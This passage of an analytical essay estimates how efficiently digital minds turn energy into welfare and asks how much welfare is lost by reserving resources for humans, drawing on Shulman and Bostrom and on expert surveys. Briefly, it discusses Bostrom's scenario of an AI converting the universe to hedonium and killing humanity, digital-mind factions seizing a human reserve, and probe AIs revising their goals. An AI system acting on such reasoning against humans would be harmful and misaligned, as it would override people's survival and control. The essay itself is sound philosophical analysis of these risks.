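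The estimate of 125 for the emulation is close to the 120-fold saving in Shulman and Bostrom's example, in which ten digital minds live for a year on the energy one human uses in a month. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because their numbers were also hypothetical.

### Hardware gain and design gain

The purpose-built mind's score has three parts:

12,500 = 125 × 2 × 50

Any human-like mind gains a factor of 125 by moving from a body to a 20-watt computer. Better mood adds a factor of 2, which engineers could also give an emulation. The remaining factor of 50 comes from design, because the purpose-built mind's hours are five times as good as the edited emulation's and it uses a tenth of the power. Someone who compares the purpose-built mind only with today's human will credit design with the whole factor of 12,500, although a mind that began as a person could achieve a factor of 250.

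Even the design gain of 50 depends on how cautiously engineers edit the emulation. The emulation in the table still does all of the original brain's computation. If engineers removed half of that computation, the emulation would score 500 and the design gain would fall to 25. If they also raised its hours to the human maximum of 6.9, it would score 1,725 and the design gain would fall to about 7. An emulation changed that much might no longer be the same person, but its template would still be a human brain.

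Changing the human baseline affects the two gains very differently.

| Mind | Human counted at 2,500 W (economy) | Human counted at 100 W (body) | Human counted at 20 W (brain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enhanced human | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Emulation | 125 | 5 | 1 |
| Edited emulation | 250 | 10 | 2 |
| Purpose-built mind | 12,500 | 500 | 100 |

Using the body as the baseline lowers the human's power from 2,500 watts to 100, so every machine's lead over the human shrinks 25-fold and the hardware gain falls from 125 to 5. The purpose-built mind still scores 50 times as much as the edited emulation, because the human's power cancels out when two machines are compared.

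The body is the fairer baseline for these inputs, because the emulation's 20 watts leave out the energy the rest of the economy would use to support it. If that support multiplied its energy use by 25, as it does for a human body, the emulation would need 500 watts. That is a fifth of the human's 2,500 watts, the same ratio as in the body column. A digital mind needs no housing or transport, so its overhead could be smaller and the gain larger. For an emulation that ran on 20 watts, a hardware gain between 5 and 125 is reasonable.

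### Where such estimates go wrong

On ordinary hardware, running the purpose-built mind a thousand times faster would leave its efficiency at 12,500, because its power draw would rise from 2 watts to 2,000. Counting the speed but not the extra power would wrongly raise its score to 12.5 million. The easiest way to catch this error is to convert power into joules per subjective hour, because speed then cancels out. Today's human uses 9 million joules per subjective hour, the emulation 72,000 and the purpose-built mind 7,200. An estimate that gives a speed but no energy use per subjective hour has probably left out the extra power.

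The worked table contains another common error, since it compares a future computer with a present-day human. With 2026 technology on both sides, the 625-watt mind scores 4 instead of 125. An emulation that updates all its synapses at fixed time steps would draw 625 kilowatts and score 0.004. With future technology on both sides, the human's energy use would change too. If better insulation, heat pumps and electric cars halved it, the hardware gain would fall from 125 to 62.5. It might also rise as people grow richer, which would lower the human's score even if their lives were no worse. Writing a date beside every input makes a mismatch obvious.

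An estimate can easily double-count digital minds' reproductive capacity. One megawatt supports 400 people at 2,500 watts each or 50,000 emulations at 20 watts each, which is 125 times as many minds. This is the same factor as the hardware gain, so multiplying the two would give a meaningless 15,625. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for listing reproductive capacity among the paths to super-beneficiaries, but allows that the passage may be in the wrong section. A reader can check for double counting by holding the energy budget fixed and seeing whether the number of minds still appears as a separate factor.

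Dependence between two factors is harder to notice. The table gives the purpose-built mind much better hours and a tenth of the computation, as if reducing computation had no effect on the quality of its hours. But if the pleasure a mind can have grows with the square root of its computation, cutting computation tenfold would reduce the quality of its hours from 10 to about 3.2 and the design gain from 50 to about 16. If pleasure grew in direct proportion to computation, the quality would fall to 1 and the design gain to 5. Cutting computation also lowers the chance that the mind has any welfare.

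Changes meant to make a mind's hours better can also interfere with one another. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing minds that don't tire of their pleasures. Mathers worries that such a mind might repeat one pleasure forever. A hedonist could accept that, but on an objective list theory that values a balance of goods, losing boredom might make the life worse, because the mind would have less reason to move on to friendship or learning.

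A formula can allow for such interactions. To measure how strongly an AI system shows five mind-like traits, Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the sum. Raising one trait from 1 to 3 adds 24 points for a system that scores 1 on every trait, but 56 points for one that already scores 3 on the other four. The squaring is a judgement, but it makes the assumed interaction between traits explicit, whereas multiplying separate factors leaves implicit the assumption that they don't interact.

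### Pessimistic and optimistic inputs

Reporting only the 12,500 would be another mistake, because other defensible inputs give wildly different results.

| Mind | Pessimistic quality | Pessimistic power | Pessimistic efficiency | Optimistic quality | Optimistic power | Optimistic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's human | 1 | 100 W | 1 | 1 | 2,500 W | 1 |
| Enhanced human | 4 | 100 W | 4 | 18 | 2,500 W | 18 |
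| Emulation | 1 | 240 W | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 W | 10,000 |
| Edited emulation | 4 | 240 W | 1.7 | 18 | 0.25 W | 180,000 |
| Purpose-built mind | 4 | 120 W | 3.3 | 1,500 | 0.00025 W | 15 billion |

The pessimistic case is unfavourable to digital minds. It assumes that the human needs only food energy, and that the emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second on chips close to the limit of conventional electronics. It also assumes that the designer can halve the computation but cannot make hours better than an enhanced human's. The enhanced human then produces more welfare per unit of energy than any digital mind, and the design gain is 2.

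Nobody has satisfactorily explained what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's, but Mathers suspects the best explanation would imply that every mind able to feel pleasure has the same maximum, which would support the cap on quality. A reader replied that the ratio between the worst pain and the best pleasure might differ from person to person, so that matching everyone's extremes would fail, and Mathers agreed that this probably defeats the simple version of the idea. The reader also proposed copying a human brain and changing it step by step so that each change made its experiences more intense. This would make a very intense mind comparable with a human if it descended from an emulation, but not if it had an entirely different design.

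In the optimistic case, each step on the mood scale doubles the intensity of the feeling. An enhanced human and an edited emulation whose moods both stay between +4 and +8 then have hours 18 times as good as today's. The emulation runs on 0.25 watts, near the minimum for conventional chips doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The purpose-built mind stays at +13, beyond the human range, and needs a thousandth of the emulation's computation, about as much as a small language model uses.

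The purpose-built mind's score ranges from 3.3 in the low case to 15 billion in the high case, although a factor of 25 in that range comes only from changing the human baseline. The design gain ranges only from 2 to about 83,000, because uncertainty about human energy use and part of the uncertainty about hardware cancel out. Both cases could be more extreme. For example, on 2026 chips, an emulation with fixed time steps would score 0.00016 against the human body.

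The range is too wide for an average to represent it. The purpose-built mind would produce 33 units of welfare per kilowatt-hour in the pessimistic case, 5,000 in the middle case and 6 billion in the optimistic case. A 1 per cent chance of the optimistic case adds 60 million to the expected value, so the other two cases barely affect it. Shiller found a similar pattern when forecasting the number of digital minds, with a 95 per cent interval that covers several orders of magnitude. Most digital minds in the median forecast are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, but participants in simulations and replacements for office workers contribute most to the expected value because their numbers become enormous in a few unlikely scenarios.

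Averages of ratios also depend on which mind's hour is the unit. Suppose a designed mind's hour is equally likely to be worth 100 human hours or a hundredth of one. On average, it is worth about 50 human hours. But a human hour is also worth about 50 designed hours on average, so each kind of hour seems fifty times as good as the other. It is better to give each case separately and say how likely it seems.

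### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad's survey is the broadest collection of expert opinion on digital minds, but it did not ask about welfare per joule. They recruited participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and approached authors who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The 67 people who took part in February and March 2025 included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Half the participants spent more than 68 minutes on the questions.

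Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and told participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's welfare capacity. The median estimate of the chance that such minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that anyone will ever create one was 73 per cent. For the chance that a given type of system could have experiences, the median estimates were 88 per cent for brain simulations, 85 per cent for other designs such as neuromorphic chips and 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. For the chance that a given type would be the first digital mind created, they were 15 per cent for brain simulations and 50 per cent for machine-learning systems.

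The high figures may reflect who took part. Of the 52 people who rated their connection to LessWrong, the EA Forum or the AI safety site Alignment Forum, at least half chose 7, the top of the scale. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola said that his own estimates are probably slightly lower than the medians. He also pointed to similar answers from a separate survey of AI researchers selected for their publications. Its 582 respondents gave a median chance of 70 per cent that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2100, close to the 65 per cent for digital minds in Caviola and Saad's survey. This is decent evidence that recruitment did not greatly raise the figures, although researchers interested in the question may have been more willing to answer.

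Other groups are more doubtful. Caviola said in the interview that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infants, that asked respondents to select the groups that include some conscious members. Future AI systems were selected by 39 per cent and current ones by 6 per cent. The survey had no "undecided" option, so someone who thought conscious AI quite possible might still not have selected it.

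The question closest to the worked table concerned minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's welfare capacity. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then estimate what share of all digital welfare would come from such super-beneficiaries ten years later. Caviola and Saad report a median of 7.5 per cent, a mean of 23.1 per cent and a most common answer of 0. (The appendix to their report gives the median as 10 per cent, from 45 answers.)

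Sceptics doubted that engineers could make the necessary breakthroughs within ten years, and saw little commercial reason to try when many small systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some expected welfare capacity to grow more slowly than computing power, because extra processing might let a mind distinguish more finely between similar states without making any of them much better. Others doubted that the threshold was meaningful.

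Participants on the other side saw no clear upper limit on how much a digital mind could feel, and they pointed to the speed of computer hardware. Utilitarians might build such minds on purpose, and humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. If even a few such minds existed, they could account for most digital welfare, so the true share is likely to be either almost nothing or almost everything. This explains much of the gap between the median and the mean.

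The survey result is consistent with the worked table. The purpose-built mind there has hours ten times as good as a human's, so at human speed it falls far short of the survey's threshold of 1,000. To pass it, the mind would have to run more than 100 times faster, which would use over 200 watts and leave its welfare per unit of energy unchanged. A reader could therefore accept or reject the 12,500 figure whether or not they expect many super-beneficiaries.

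The instructions also discouraged extreme answers. *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked participants for median estimates and suggested that anyone weighing several futures focus on the middle one. Someone who gave super-beneficiaries a 20 per cent chance of dominating digital welfare could therefore correctly answer 0. This makes the survey good evidence that most participants did not expect super-beneficiaries within ten years of the first digital mind, but poor evidence about super-beneficiaries' expected share of welfare. The participants' comments rarely addressed the published arguments for super-beneficiaries, so Caviola and Saad could not tell whether the sceptics had rejected those arguments or never encountered them.

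The table treats every digital mind's experience as good on balance, but the survey gives some reason to question that. Participants leaned slightly towards expecting the total welfare of digital minds to be positive ten years after the first one, but a fifth expected it to be negative. They mentioned distressing training, monotonous work and owners who did not believe that the minds could feel anything.

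Energy came up only in the written comments. One consideration was that digital minds would at first be about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness, then improve. That puts the initial hardware gain near 1, in line with 2026 chips and far below the table's 125.

The forecasts of how fast digital minds will multiply seem to assume much more. The median participant expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, such minds would together match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans. At 625 watts each, a trillion human-like minds would draw 625 terawatts, about 30 times the world's present energy use. At the emulation's 20 watts each, they would draw 20 terawatts, about as much as the world uses now. Purpose-built minds that each drew 2 watts and had ten times a human's capacity would need only 0.2 terawatts for the same total. One argument for the fast forecast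 was that "effective" computing power grows more than tenfold a year, a figure that counts better software as well as more chips. Better software saves energy by doing the same job in fewer operations, and the tenfold cut in power in the table's design gain comes from the same saving.

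## How much is lost by keeping humans

If purpose-built minds are more efficient than humans, every joule that goes to a human produces less welfare than it could have. The size of the loss depends on *h*, the share of all energy that goes to humans, and *G*, the efficiency of purpose-built minds divided by that of the humans. For most of the choices a civilisation might face, *h* matters far more than *G*.

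### The loss formula

Suppose a civilisation has an amount of energy *E*, and that each unit of it produces 1 unit of welfare in humans or *G* units in purpose-built minds. If purpose-built minds got everything, total welfare would be G × E. If humans keep a share *h*, the total is h × E from the humans plus (1 − h) × G × E from the other minds. The difference between the two totals is h × E × (G − 1). Dividing it by G × E gives

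**share of achievable welfare lost = h × (1 − 1/G).**

When *G* is above 1, the expression in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the loss never exceeds *h*. At worst, a civilisation wastes all the energy in its *reserve*, the share of resources it sets aside for humans. The reserve does not reduce the welfare anyone gets from the remaining resources.

In the earlier worked example, a purpose-built mind was 12,500 times as efficient as a present-day human and 50 times as efficient as an edited emulation. Both figures depend on assumed inputs.

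| Share kept for human minds | Loss if G = 50 | Loss if G = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0098% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.98% | 1% |
| 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% | 98% | 99.992% |

Someone who thinks *G* is 50 and someone who thinks it is 12,500 therefore agree, to within a fiftieth, on how much welfare a reserve loses. They disagree mainly about the last row, a future made up entirely of human-like minds. Such a future keeps 1/*G* of the achievable welfare, which is 2 per cent if *G* is 50 and 0.008 per cent if it is 12,500.

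The formula assumes that *G* is at least 1, but it might be lower. With the pessimistic inputs, a purpose-built mind scored 3.3 and an enhanced human scored 4, so *G* was about 0.83. In that case, each joule given to purpose-built minds would produce about 17 per cent less welfare than a joule given to enhanced humans.

Purpose-built minds might also have no welfare at all. In that case, a civilisation that kept 0.01 per cent for humans would lose 99.99 per cent of the welfare it could have had. Such a small reserve is poor insurance for someone who measures success as a fraction of the possible total, but much better insurance for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and do well, because 0.01 per cent of a large enough total is still enormous.

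### How large a reserve humans need

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, of which about 5.5 × 10²⁴, or one part in 2.2 billion, fall on the Earth. People use far less. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency put world energy use in 2025 at 655 exajoules, or 6.55 × 10²⁰ joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a total above 600 exajoules.

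| What humans keep | Energy per year | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Present energy use | 6.6 × 10²⁰ J | 1 part in 18 trillion |
| All sunlight that falls on the Earth | 5.5 × 10²⁴ J | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| A 0.01% reserve | 1.2 × 10³⁰ J | 1 part in 10,000 |

The 0.01 per cent reserve would give each of today's 8.2 billion people about 4.7 terawatts, more than a fifth of the power the whole world uses now. A civilisation that used all the Sun's light would need almost none of it to keep humans at their present standard of living.

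This holds only if the human population does not grow to match the reserve. At the present average of 2,500 watts each, 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output could support 15 billion billion people. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach that number in about 2,100 years. After that, people would have to become poorer, have fewer children or take a larger share of the Sun's output, so a promise of a fixed reserve must include some limit on population.

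The near term looks very different because nearly all the energy the world produces today serves human needs, so *h* is close to 1. Data centres' electricity demand grew 17 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), but industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still accounted for most of the growth in total electricity demand. If someone could build the purpose-built minds of the worked example now, moving 1 per cent of the world's energy to them would create 125 times as much welfare as all living humans have. But people would have to give up some of the energy that now heats their homes and grows their food.

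The case is weaker on present chips, because the 625-watt mind described earlier would be only four times as efficient as a human, and nobody has the software to run one. If humans keep everything, the formula still gives a loss of 75 per cent, which is a large fraction of a very small total.

How long human needs take up a large share of energy depends on how fast energy use grows. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, notes that at 2.3 per cent a year, energy use would equal all the sunlight that falls on the Earth after 400 years, and the Sun's whole output within 1,350. The International Energy Agency put growth in 2025 at 1.3 per cent, and at that rate reaching those levels would take about 700 and 2,400 years. An economy run by robots might grow much faster. If it doubled its energy use every year, it would use as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight in about 13 years.

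At that first level, humanity's present energy use would take about 0.012 per cent of the energy, slightly more than the 0.01 per cent reserve in the table's last row. On Earth alone, that reserve would not quite support humanity's present standard of living, even if solar panels caught all the sunlight. It would become generous only once the civilisation got energy from space.

The years before then matter very little to the long-run total. If energy use grew at 2.3 per cent a year for 400 years, people would use about 2.4 × 10²⁶ joules in total, which the Sun gives off in less than a second. Humans could keep all of that energy, and the loss would be too small to detect in the total welfare of the next billion years. This conclusion depends on a long future. Someone who expects civilisation to end within a century has much more reason to care how it uses energy this decade.

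### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They judge C to be about 99.99 per cent as good as B for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, which agrees with the formula. They suggest that C may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as A for ordinary humans, because digital minds would make the world so rich. So while the outcome is uncertain, those who prefer A and those who prefer B both have reason to accept a smaller chance of their preferred policy in return for a larger chance of C.

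Bostrom had already proposed a reserve for humans in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, and which discovers that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into hedonium. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would prefer to spare "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

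The Milky Way is one part in a hundred billion of the total, much less than the Earth's share of the Sun's light. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), counts only 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could ever affect, which would make the Milky Way one part in 20 billion.

### Is a small fraction a small loss?

Haggstrom objects that the fraction is irrelevant. Bostrom's choice changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere should not affect how anyone judges it. Excusing the choice by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. The choice might mean that 10²⁴ beings flourish in the galaxy where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived. Haggstrom thinks this would be a far greater wrong than any that people have ever committed,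 if morality really requires maximising pleasure.

On the worked example's assumptions, the absolute loss is vast even for a much smaller reserve. If humans kept only the sunlight that falls on the Earth and went on using as much energy as they do now, purpose-built minds could have turned that sunlight into about 100 million times the total welfare of everyone now alive.

Haggstrom's objection succeeds for a person who has full control and believes in maximising total welfare. Such a person should prefer B to C, even though the fraction is small. Haggstrom says he shares Bostrom's preference for sparing the galaxy, and he does not claim that he would choose B himself. But he objects to Bostrom presenting this preference as compatible with giving morality great weight.

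The fraction does matter when nobody has full control. If people would resist a plan to replace them, policy B might have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Policy C is worth 0.9999 times as much, so a utilitarian should prefer it if its chance of success is above 50.005 per cent, which winning over even a few opponents would achieve.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reasons in the same way about delay. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years loses only around 1 per cent of the total. He concludes that a utilitarian should accept such a delay, despite the enormous number of potential lives lost, if it reduced the risk of never settling the galaxies by one percentage point.

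### Would humans get 90 per cent of the benefit?

Shulman and Bostrom's claim that 0.01 per cent of the resources would give humans 90 per cent of the benefit is less secure. David Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that they never explain why this would be so. A very productive economy does not guarantee it. Mathers assumes they mean that extra resources do less and less for people who already live well.

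The table tests this for today's 8.2 billion people, assuming that they live long enough to use the resources. It shows the welfare gain from 0.01 per cent of the energy as a share of the gain from all of it, with both gains measured from the present 2,500 watts each. The figure of 10²² stars comes from *No Easy Eutopia* and covers the part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could affect. Each rule for how welfare rises with energy is an assumption.

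| How a person's welfare rises with energy | If the total is one Sun | If the total is 10²² Suns |
|---|---|---|
| It stops rising at a level well below the reserve | 100% | 100% |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 70% | 89% |
| It rises with the square root of energy | 1% | 1% |
| It rises in proportion to energy | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The 90 per cent figure is about right if each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare and humanity can reach the whole affectable universe. It is much too high if returns diminish more slowly.

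In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gives reasons for and against thinking that returns to resources diminish quickly. One reason to think they do is that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology could turn resources into a longer subjective life and much greater mental capacities, and it is not obvious that a person's billionth year must be worth less than the thousandth. An emulation that valued every extra year equally would be on the table's last line. The first line is more realistic for people who want only comfort, good company and a few centuries of health.

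This uncertainty affects how attractive the compromise is compared with policy A, but it hardly affects whether humans would do well. Even on the last line, each person would have almost two billion times as much energy as today. The danger is that people who expect to use far more than that would reject the offer and hold out for a larger share.

### Would the arrangement last?

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is to keep either side from harming the other once both exist. Theft, war or even ordinary principles of fairness could undermine a reserve for humans. If a government divided the world's present energy equally among eight billion humans and a trillion digital minds, each would get about 20 watts. That is ample for a digital mind that needs 2 watts, but only a fifth of what a human needs in food alone. If every adult mind had one vote, the digital minds would also control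 taxes and property law.

Mathers replies that fairness need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people call this unfair to those without disabilities. A government could likewise give humans more because they need more to survive. This answers the worry about subsistence well, but it doesn't justify 4.7 terawatts per person, which is far more than anyone needs.

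Shulman and Bostrom address the voting problem by asking what people would accept if humans, like software, could copy themselves at will. Countries would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by making the most clones. Someone who made copies might have to share one vote with them. If that would be fair to humans, a similar rule could be fair to digital minds.

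They also suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when those minds design later generations. They compare this with the common view that societies may protect minorities whose support is expensive. Their examples include the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they recognise that there may be something wrong with designing a mind to consent. Most people accept parents teaching their children to respect their elders, but many would object to parents editing an embryo's genes for the same purpose.

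If digital minds held 99.99 per cent of the resources and acted together, they would gain proportionally very little by seizing the rest, which gives humans some protection. A small faction of them could gain much more relative to what it already had, because a reserve of 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The protection would therefore depend on institutions that stop factions from acting alone, and nobody has shown how to make such institutions last for millions of years.

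### Expanding first and producing welfare later

A civilisation that wants happy lives might seem to be at a disadvantage against one that wants only to spread, because it stops to build homes while the other puts everything into new probes. If this disadvantage were decisive, most of the universe would go to minds that care little about welfare, and setting aside resources for humans would be a minor issue.

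Probes that will eventually produce welfare can behave exactly like probes that only spread until there is nowhere left to go. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of engineering designs, so an extra instruction to start producing welfare later would add almost nothing to its mass. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, then after ten billion light-years the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel near the speed of light. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the probes would run out of new places to go before this gap became important. In an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, the gap would eventually matter, because the faster probes would go around the slower ones and enclose them.

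Waiting therefore loses very little, and it also helps humans. A civilisation can send out probes before deciding how much to convert or into what. Launching a small probe might take about a millionth of the energy in the sunlight that falls on the Earth in a year, less than 1 per cent of the energy people now use annually. Humans could keep nearly everything they have at home while the civilisation's total energy supply grew, so their share would shrink without anyone taking energy from them.

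The argument requires more patience than any human institution has shown, because the probes would have to follow instructions from billions of years earlier. Error-correcting codes can protect the instructions from random change far better than biology protects genes, but they can't stop a probe's own AI from revising its goals. Settled stars might also need to use much of their energy for defence. If neighbours are peaceful and the instructions survive, expanding before conversion loses almost nothing. If either condition fails, the loss could be far greater than any reserve.

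### When full conversion is not worth the trouble

Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, questions whether even a civilisation devoted to pleasure would turn every planet into hedonium. The argument assumes that each further improvement in the quality of experience takes more resources than the last (convex costs). A robot that has brought one planet up to a moderate standard might therefore do more good by moving to an untouched planet than by perfecting the first.

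Suppose a robot needs 1 year to bring a planet to 50 per cent of its potential, 10 years to reach 90 per cent, and 100 years to reach 99 per cent. In a century, with plenty of planets nearby, it could bring 100 of them to 50 per cent, the equivalent of 50 perfect planets. If it aimed for 90 per cent each time, it would finish only 10, the equivalent of 9. Total welfare is therefore greatest with many mediocre minds.

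The result changes when planets are scarce. If the robot can reach only ten planets in the century, it should spend ten years on each, and the total is 9 instead of 5. Trammell makes the related point that spreading through space has diminishing returns, so with a finite time horizon it is generally better to bring planets to a higher standard.

This is compatible with expansion before conversion. A civilisation that settles everything within reach and converts it afterwards has no unsettled planets left to expand to, and it has billions of years to raise the quality of each planet it holds. Trammell's mediocre mix applies mainly to the period of expansion and to civilisations that convert as they go.

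Neither version strengthens the case for human-like minds much. If purpose-built minds were made in a hurry and reached only half their potential, *G* would fall from 12,500 to 6,250, and an all-human future would lose 99.984 per cent of the achievable welfare instead of 99.992 per cent. Even if *G* started at 50, halving it to 25 would reduce the loss only from 98 to 96 per cent. Human minds would be competitive during the expansion only if copying them were much quicker than designing anything better. That is conceivable for emulations, because their design would already be finished.

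### How the loss depends on what matters

The formula counts every unit of welfare equally, regardless of who has it or how much already exists. Other ways of valuing welfare would give different losses. The table uses *G* = 12,500 and assumes that the purpose-built minds would have good lives.

| Ethical view | Loss from a 0.01% reserve | Loss if all energy goes to human-like minds |
|---|---|---|
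| Total welfare | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Strict person-affecting | None | None |
| Bounded value, with good and bad added together first | Almost none | Almost none |
| Bounded value, with suffering counted separately | Depends on suffering in the reserve | Depends on suffering in those lives |
| Group prioritarianism, square-root version | Almost none | 99% |

#### Person-affecting views

Philosophers use the term "person-affecting" for views like Narveson's, which favour making people happy over making more happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, keeping all the energy for humans loses nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further, in an argument that Shulman and Bostrom mention. He thinks humans have a moral reason not to create beings with greater claims than their own, since those beings could demand resources that humans need.

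Mathers argues that the climate change objection does not settle the matter. The climate example refutes the principle that an act is good only if it benefits somebody, but someone can reject that principle and still hold that creating happy people is neutral. The example does not obviously refute this neutrality claim, which is enough to imply that leaving minds unbuilt is no loss.

Weaker versions give existing people extra weight. If the welfare of new minds counts for 1 per cent as much as that of people alive now, then in a choice between those people and purpose-built minds, a *G* of 12,500 becomes 125, and a *G* of 50 becomes 0.5, which would favour the existing people. But even a large extra weight for existing people is no reason to fill the galaxies with new human-like minds. Those minds would be as new as the purpose-built ones, so the ratio between the two stays at 50 or 12,500.

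A person-affecting view also makes speed matter more. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian should always put safety before speed, but someone who cares about existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during a delay. Even a 1 per cent chance that some people alive now could live to share in the wealth of the galaxies might give them an enormous expected benefit.

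Asymmetric views hold that people have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. On these views, the main question about purpose-built minds is whether any of them would suffer. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any compromise to include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off.

#### Bounded value

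Value may have a ceiling, so that a good enough future cannot get much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this idea by describing a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, living wonderfully happy and free lives on the Earth or beyond. If value rises in proportion to resources, this future achieves almost none of the possible value, and even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion. Many people find that absurd. On the proportional view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is also better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia.

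Even if the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, the formula applies almost unchanged when the universe is very large and contains many other civilisations. Humanity's contribution is then a tiny step along the value curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny step.

A ceiling on value makes the loss small only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low. Suppose the value of a future with welfare *W* is W/(W + K), where *K* is the welfare of the common-sense utopia. That utopia then reaches 50 per cent of the ceiling. At 2,500 watts each, the Sun's output could support 1.5 trillion times as many people as that utopia contains. If they were equally happy, their future would fall short of the ceiling by less than one part in a trillion. A future full of purpose-built minds could add almost nothing to that, however large *G* is.

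On this kind of view, we lose practically nothing by keeping humans. But much depends on how the view treats suffering. It can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to the result, or it can limit the good and the bad separately and then add the two.

The first method gives the easy result above, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has implausible consequences. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, the total would be zero. Under this method, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn that future from one no better than extinction into one that has achieved most of what is possible.

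Under the second method, even a tiny proportion of suffering greatly reduces the value of the future. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, suffering on the scale of one star system would lose more than half of the achievable value. This reverses the usual conclusion about the Milky Way reserve. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans filled it and a tenth of their experience remained bad, the suffering would equal billions of star systems' worth, and reserving the galaxy for them would ruin the future as a whole. A reserve for eight billion people would lose a little under 1 per cent of the achievable value by the same curve, and enhanced humans who never felt bad would cause no loss.

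Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make a near-best future easy to reach, but they don't claim to know how to weigh the views against one another. If someone divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views, two of them bounded, and sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each, the common-sense utopia scores about 0.53. But that scale is arbitrary, and they think the more reasonable methods give the unbounded view more weight. Under those methods, an all-human future is still a serious loss.

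They also describe the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a low score on any one of them makes the whole product low. If there are five independent factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is about 0.03. So mistakes in designing the minds that get the other 99.99 per cent could easily lose far more value than the reserve does.

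#### Priority to the worse-off group

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but this doesn't protect humans from super-beneficiaries. Suppose the energy that supports one human could support ten purpose-built minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. If value is proportional to the square root of each individual's welfare, the ten minds together contribute 100 times as much value as the human.

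Group prioritarianism gives the priority to groups instead of individuals. Part of its appeal comes from cases like an endangered species. If a new shopping mall would give humans twice as much welfare as a nature reserve would give the last polar bears, many people would still save the bears. The view adds up the welfare of each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results. With the square root, the best division of energy maximises

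**√(G × (1 − h)) + √h,**

which happens when h = 1/(1 + G). For *G* = 1,000, humans should get about 0.1 per cent. For *G* = 10,000, they should get about 0.01 per cent, the very share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. For *G* = 50 they should get about 2 per cent.

The match with policy C is striking, but the square root is only one possible function. If the function is a logarithm, humans should get half of everything, however large *G* is. Eliminating humans is also far worse under the logarithm. With the square root and *G* = 12,500, giving humans nothing reduces total value by only 0.004 per cent, so a slight gain elsewhere could outweigh humanity's disappearance. With the logarithm, the loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Choosing a function between these extremes because it gives humans a suitable share would be circular, since the function is supposed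 to determine that share.

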